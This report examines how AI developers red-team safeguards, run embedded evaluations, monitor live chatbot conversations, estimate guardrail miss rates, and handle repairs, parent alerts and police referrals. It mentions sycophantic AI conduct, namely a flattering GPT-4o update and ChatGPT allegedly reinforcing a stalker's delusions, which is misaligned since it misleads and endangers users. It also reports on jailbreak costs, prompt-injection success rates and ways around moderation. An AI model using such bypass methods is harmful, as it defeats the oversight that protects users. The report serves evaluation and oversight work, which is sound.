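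UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their protections, internal policies and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off individual layers so that the testers could examine the others. The two teams met roughly every week. The testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again.

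This red teaming produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain classifiers. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they found ways for harmful material to bypass moderation altogether, which tests of the model alone would have missed.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding an attack that worked broadly then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned. This is before-and-after evidence from the same testers, but there was no comparison group, and OpenAI did not publish the starting and final success rates. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also mentions "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details.

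### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators can examine how a company trains and monitors its models, which they could not learn just by chatting with the finished product.

A pilot had already taken place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers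 could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Later agreements allow more openness. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to leave out narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may tell readers about the omission and whether it thinks the omission was justified. Anthropic also plans two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest will need its permission to publish.

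thezvi noted that OpenAI presented its November agreements with Apollo Research and three other evaluators as fulfilling the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's broader promise.

Financial ties make it harder for evaluators to be independent. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it still depends on companies for free access to their models, which it could lose if it offended them.

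Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect employees and the company's legitimate secrets.

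### A public tracker with commercial ties

Most embedded work concerns a few large companies, but buyers also need to compare products. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover subjects such as chemical and biological misuse, and agents that follow hostile instructions hidden in a document. Others can examine and cite the data.

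Gray Swan sells security products and does private evaluations for AI companies. It also developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes models that the tracker covers. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and follows a published conflict-of-interest policy.

The first results don't suggest that NVIDIA received favours. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers got an NVIDIA model to follow hidden instructions 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the worst result on that test. The best result was 2.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But commercial influence may also affect which tests a company designs or how it words them, and one poor score can't rule that out. Publishing the private clients' names next to the results would let readers judge for themselves.

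### How often to test, when to stop and what to publish

No source gives a tested answer to how often red teaming should take place, but developers could set a rough schedule based on cost. Permanent tests are cheap enough to run after every change, and an automated search can run every night. Expert campaigns are expensive, so they make most sense when the system gains a new ability or enters a new market.

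Deciding when to stop testing is harder, because a test that finds no faults cannot prove that none remain. One possible measure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, this was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a search costing $14,200 found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could continue until a search costs more than a plausible attacker would spend. But a state could spend far more than a teenager, and the cost falls sharply once somebody posts a working method online.

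A steady failure rate is a poor reason to stop testing. In the CART runs with GPT-5.5 as challenger, the average rate rose only from 57.73% at 225 cases to 57.83% at 285, but the search could still have been finding new faults at the same pace. It is better to count the distinct faults each further batch of tests reveals, and to run more tests if the last batch found a serious one.

Outsiders can't check a red-teaming exercise from a summary alone, but publishing a working attack helps criminals. Feffer and colleagues found that some organisations published the full instructions for their exercises, some withheld them to prevent misuse and others did not describe them at all. They propose that an organisation which can't publish its instructions should at least describe their length, scope, examples and definitions. It could also report the number of testers, the hours spent, the kinds of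 faults found and the date of each fix, and keep the attack itself private until users have the fixed version. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which the company helped to found and which plans to write common specifications for assessments.

### Whether more red teaming reduces harm

Besides objecting to unrepaired faults, Majumdar and colleagues think current red teaming starts too late, when the company has already built the product, and concentrates on tricking the model. A team could spend weeks on jailbreaks for the pharmacy's chatbot without asking whether customers should get dosage advice from a chatbot at all.

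The best argument for red teaming is that it finds failures other methods miss. CAISI's attack combined two software flaws with a weakness in the model, and a fixed list of prompts would not have included it. CAISI's experts had at first dismissed the flaws as useless. People found the ways around OpenAI's moderation only when they attacked the whole product.

Both sides can be right about different exercises. To tell these exercises apart, it would help to know how many serious faults the testers reported, how many the company fixed, how long the fixes took, and how many held up when someone else retested them. The number of testers or hours alone shows how much effort a company made, but not whether it fixed the faults.

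Even a fix that works may not reduce real-world harm. FAR.AI warns that an attacker who is refused may move to a weaker system, in which case the first company's record improves but the victims are no better off. Harm to ordinary users is less likely to move elsewhere, because someone who asks about painkillers and gets a good answer has no reason to try another chatbot.

The evidence from OpenAI's work with the two institutes shows how hard its safeguards were to defeat, but not how many people came to harm. A developer could get closer to measuring harm by counting how often each fault appears in real conversations before and after its fix, and comparing the change with similar faults still awaiting repair. This wouldn't require delaying any repairs, since a developer never fixes all its faults on the same day. The method would work for common failures such as bad dosage advice, but the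 rarest and most severe misuse would produce too few cases for a useful comparison.

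## Monitoring live conversations and correcting failures

Red teaming finds failures that testers can imagine or provoke. Only live use shows how often ordinary users encounter them, which ones the guardrails miss and whether a fix works outside the test. Some harms are visible only across conversations. For example, fifty accounts might each ask for a few harmless political posts and together run an influence campaign.

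### What each signal can show

Classifier flags are the fastest signal because classifiers can check every message as it arrives, but they cover only the harms they can detect. User reports can reveal other harms if someone notices them and knows whom to tell. WXXI News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, while her parents, a close friend and her therapist didn't know how serious her situation was. The friend found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations months after Rottenberg's death, so a developer relying on user reports would have learned nothing in time to help.

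Complaints can also come from people who aren't users. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former partner's delusions while he harassed her. She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025 and says the company promised to investigate but never followed up. She also alleges that OpenAI's tools had already flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons". OpenAI briefly suspended the account, then restored it after a human review. No court has tested these claims yet, but a developer can easily check each outside complaint against earlier flags on the same account.

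People who read a sample of conversations can find failures that nobody reported and no classifier detected. Reading them is slow and exposes private conversations to staff. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns without staff having to read the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works. A language model summarises what each user asked for, leaving out personal details. Clio groups similar summaries and removes small groups, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model then grades each group's description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

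*Clio* (2024) reports that Anthropic used 500,000 randomly chosen conversations from late 2024 to examine its safety classifiers, comparing what they flagged with groups of conversations on the same topic. If a classifier flagged none of the conversations in a group about poisons, analysts have probably found a gap in its coverage.

Removing small groups protects users but hides rare failures. With a minimum group size of 50 in a sample of 500,000, a problem must occur in at least 1 conversation in 10,000 to form its own group. For some analyses, Anthropic samples replies instead of conversations, so a conversation with 40 replies is about 40 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply. This would help find failures that develop late in long conversations, but the classifier study gave every conversation the same chance of being sampled. Clio's privacy protection also depends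 partly on language models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* examines how someone could extract private information from Clio's output.

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to detect misuse spread over many interactions. A model summarises each interaction, then examines an account's summaries together for worrying patterns. Staff also investigate sudden spikes in an account's activity and watch the forums where hackers exchange methods.

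### Estimating what the guardrails miss

Suppose a service has a million unflagged conversations in a month. Reviewers read a random 5% of them and find 5 failures. Each conversation had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so the best estimate is 5 × 20 = 100 failures in all.

Small counts vary a lot by chance, so the estimate needs a range. If samples like this contained 1.62 failures on average, reviewers would find 5 or more only 2.5% of the time. If the average were 11.67, they would find 5 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Multiplying both averages by 20 gives a 95% range of roughly 32 to 233. Even if the reviewers had found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 × 20 = 60.

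To calculate a miss rate, the developer also needs to know how many failures the guardrail caught. If reviewers checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 300 failures, the estimated miss rate is 100/(300 + 100) = 25%, with a range of about 10% to 44%.

Reviewing only the flagged conversations can't produce this figure, as two invented services show:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
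| Flagged conversations | 400 | 400 |
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 300 | 300 |
| Failures without a flag | 10 | 3,000 |
| Miss rate | 3% | 91% |

Reviewers who read only the flags would find that 75% are correct on each service, but they couldn't tell from them that Service B misses ten failures for every one it catches.

Reviewers' mistakes also skew the count of failures. A 5% sample of a million conversations contains 50,000. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 as a failure, they will report about 5 false failures, so a second person should check each reported failure. Reviewers also miss real failures. If they catch only 80% of them, 5 confirmed failures in the sample imply about 125 among the million conversations, rather than 100.

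A developer can use reviewers' time better by sampling more heavily where failures are likely, such as among conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold. It then has to weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. If reviewers read half of these borderline conversations and find 20 failures, the estimated total is 40. If they read 1% of the rest and find 2, the estimated total is 200. Without weighting, most misses would appear to be borderline, when most may be in conversations the classifier scored as safe. But an estimate based on 2 failures is very uncertain, so the developer should read more of those conversations before changing the threshold.

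### Containing a confirmed failure

When reviewers confirm a failure, the developer first has to stop it from continuing, which may mean blocking a phrase, switching off a feature or suspending an account. But a suspended user may be able to open another account. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days. Police say the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Ground News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police had named the suspect.

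OpenAI has since announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user shows signs of fixating on violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company may also pause an account after several conversations are ended this way. These measures limit what ChatGPT can contribute to an attack, but they could also cut off a user whom a careful reply might have calmed.

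### Choosing a repair

The fastest fixes usually affect the largest number of harmless conversations. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced a "safety router" that sends emotional requests to more restrictive models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens*. Users still get an answer, but the router may send someone grieving for a pet to the same restrictive model as someone in danger.

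A new rule can be equally broad. Under limits that OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", even if the detail is available elsewhere online. Attackers therefore can't get round the limit by inventing a purpose, but it also restricts historians and journalists who need the detail for their work.

Retraining the model can change how it answers, which a filter can't do. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that an update in October 2025 raised GPT-5's compliance with OpenAI's standards from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. Automated graders produced these figures. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* adds that the suicide and self-harm test used more than 1,000 conversations.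 The figures don't measure how many real users received a bad reply before or after the update.

A developer can withdraw a model quickly if it has kept an earlier version, as OpenAI had when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. A company can also withdraw a service from one group of users. WSB-TV's *Parents grapple with AI safety for children after teen’s death* reported that Character.AI barred minors in late 2025, about a year after Sewell Setzer's mother sued. Minors may avoid the restriction by giving a false age, as they may with ChatGPT for Teens.

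The speeds below are rough, since they depend on the system and the fault:

| Repair | Usual speed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rule or redirection | Minutes to days | Blocks or weakens harmless answers |
| Retrained classifier | Days to months | Changes which harmless messages it flags |
| Retrained behaviour | Weeks to months | May change replies on unrelated subjects |
| Withdrawal | Hours to days | Removes useful functions, or restores an older version's faults |

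A developer can combine a quick block with retraining. For example, it might block a dangerous dosage answer within the hour, accept some over-refusal while it retrains the model, and then remove the block.

### Checking the repair and telling people

After retesting a repair, the developer should read a fresh random sample of live conversations and measure what happens to users, since an intervention can appear on schedule without changing anything. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* gives a mild example. OpenAI added reminders that encourage teenagers to use Study mode, which offers hints instead of answers. With Study mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of test runs with homework assignments, but ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. The reminder didn't necessarily cause the rise, because the underlying model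 may also have changed.

Users need to know about a failure if they may have acted on the chatbot's answer. If a pharmacy's chatbot gave a wrong dose for three days, the pharmacy should contact everyone who asked about that medicine, because a notice on its website would miss most of them. It can contact them only if it kept a record of who asked, which is one practical argument for logs. Where the law requires an incident report, the developer should include both the confirmed case and its estimate of similar cases it missed.

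Even a careful fix may not reduce harm. Experts quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* article "OpenAI installs parental controls following teen's death" (2025) welcomed OpenAI's changes but said nobody could know whether they would be enough, because there was too little long-term data to predict which protections would work.

### Alerts to parents and friends

Some systems respond to danger by contacting someone other than the user. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews each case. If they find signs of acute distress, the company contacts the linked parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI expects some false alarms but considers them better than failing to alert a parent. In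 July 2026 it began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users name one adult as a contact, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, which gives the general reason but no part of the chat. OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour.

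Human review removes many false alarms but can also add misses. Suppose a service covers a million teenagers, of whom 1,000 are in acute danger in a given week. The software detects 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Reviewers then confirm 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones:

| | Teenagers in danger | Other teenagers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
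| Parent alerted after review | 810 | 500 | 62% |

More than nine in ten alerts would be wrong without reviewers, but adding them raises the number of teenagers in danger whom the system misses from 100 to 190. The reviewers also have to read 10,890 cases each week. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 45 people, some of whom have to work at night to meet a one-hour target.

In Common Sense Media's tests before the teen version launched, one alert arrived three hours after the account's first crisis-level message and another arrived three days after it. The two alerts after the launch each arrived within an hour of testing on the subject. Neither later alert included the time of the worrying conversation, and OpenAI didn't repeat the alerts as similar conversations continued.

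Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of one message. This is plausible, since new accounts in its tests produced no alerts, but four alerts are too few to establish it. Some of the new accounts were also within the three-hour waiting period after linking, which OpenAI added to a help page after the testers had shared their draft. A fair comparison would send the same messages at the same time from new and old accounts, all linked the day before. The institute also reported that on some mental health apps designed for teenagers, a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

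An unreliable alert can be worse than none if parents depend on it. Suppose parents would notice half of all crises by themselves, and the alerts catch 30%. If parents stay just as attentive, and the alerts are independent of what parents notice, parents learn of 65% of crises (1 − 0.5 × 0.7). If they relax and notice only 20% by themselves, they learn of 44% (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), less than the 50% they would notice without alerts. OpenAI should therefore publish the miss rate to parents as prominently as it advertises the feature.

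A correct alert can also go to the wrong person. One of Common Sense Media's invented users was a 14-year-old girl who wrote that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Adults can choose a safe contact, but a teenager's alert goes to the parent who linked the account. Letting teenagers name a second adult, such as a grandparent or school counsellor, would reduce this danger, though reviewers would still have to decide when not to tell the parent.

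### Referrals to the police

A police referral can prevent a killing, but it can also send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing fiction. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's policy required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen employees discussed the user's messages and some urged managers to contact the police. The company decided the messages did not meet the threshold.

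Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes another disputed case. A Texas teenager role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him either, and the employees who spoke about the case knew of no violence that followed. The messages in both cases alarmed staff, who couldn't know whether violence would follow. A single outcome, terrible or harmless, doesn't prove whether the threshold for reporting was right. To judge that, a developer would need to follow up many cases, both reported and unreported.

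OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Its staff had typically made about 15 to 30 a year, according to the people quoted in the investigation. At the new pace, the annual total would be roughly 27 to 53 times as high. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure. The rise may reflect a lower threshold for referral, better detection, more dangerous users or some mixture.

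In one case that led to an arrest, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that he began discussing the break-up with ChatGPT in March 2026. Federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. The woman had kept screenshots of his threats, so the police had evidence beyond the chat. He had written that he would kill her by the end of the month, and that deadline could easily pass while a case moves from a company to a federal agency and then to a sheriff.

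A user's messages alone could also mislead reviewers. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, describes a US man who was arrested after he told ChatGPT about a plan to kill and OpenAI reported him. He claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. Reviewers can't check such claims from a conversation, and may have to treat them as true if a life is at risk.

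### Privacy and detection

The OpenAI employees who investigated dangerous users wanted to notify the police much more often, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users. The company also warned that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Sam Altman's earlier comments had favoured privacy, but in 2025 he said it would be reasonable to call the authorities about a young person seriously discussing suicide if the company couldn't reach the parents, according to Fox News' *ChatGPT may alert police on suicidal teens*.

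People who expect to be monitored may stop confiding in a chatbot. Some would turn to a friend or doctor, but others might tell nobody. These cases include no figures on which group is larger, so neither side can show that its policy saves more lives.

J argues in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that companies exaggerate the conflict between safety and privacy, because many designs improve both. An alert without a transcript is one example. Reviewers can also estimate a miss rate from conversations without names, and the company needs to identify the user only when a case passes the threshold for action, such as contacting a parent. Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous if it describes someone's job, town and illness, so even this sample needs strict limits on access and a deletion date.

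Operators can't sample every conversation. Anthropic, for example, left business accounts and customers with zero data retention out of its Clio analyses. An operator that stores no chats can still run a classifier while the system writes a reply and count how often the classifier blocks one, but it can't later read unflagged conversations, connect warning signs from different weeks or investigate a complaint. Encrypting messages on their way to the operator doesn't prevent live classification, because the model needs readable text to produce a reply. If the model runs entirely on the user's device, however, the operator may never receive the text.

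An operator without logs could ask volunteers to share their conversations for review. This would help find common faults, but people with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer. The operator of a companion chatbot used by teenagers has a strong reason to keep logs, because without them it can't measure how many problems go undetected. Confidentiality probably matters more than the lost information if the chatbot is a tool that lawyers use to draft contracts.

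### The missing harm rates

OpenAI publishes more figures than it did in 2024, but most of them measure users' distress or the company's own actions. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts the reports the company makes to NCMEC, the US centre that receives reports of child sexual exploitation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* describes OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT.

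| Published figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages show possible suicidal planning or intent | How many of these users received a harmful reply |
| 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC, January to June 2026 | How many were correct, and how many cases the system missed |
| More than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 | How many involved real danger |
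| Nearly half of teenagers' chats with a break reminder paused or ended within five minutes | How many would have done so without the reminder |

OpenAI cautioned that the conversations behind its suicide estimate are hard to detect and measure. The company could easily improve the last figure by withholding the reminder from a random group and comparing that group with the rest.

OpenAI also cited unpublished data when it disputed Common Sense Media's findings. The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT had shown hotline details to under-18s more often during the test period. That would also happen if more teenagers were in crisis or if the filter reacted to more harmless messages. To show that teenagers were better protected, OpenAI would need the share of those in crisis who saw a hotline, which requires estimating how many its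 software missed.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027. To let outsiders judge its monitoring, the company would need to state how many alerts and referrals it sent, how many proved correct, how long the slowest took, and how many failures reviewers found in a random sample of unflagged conversations.
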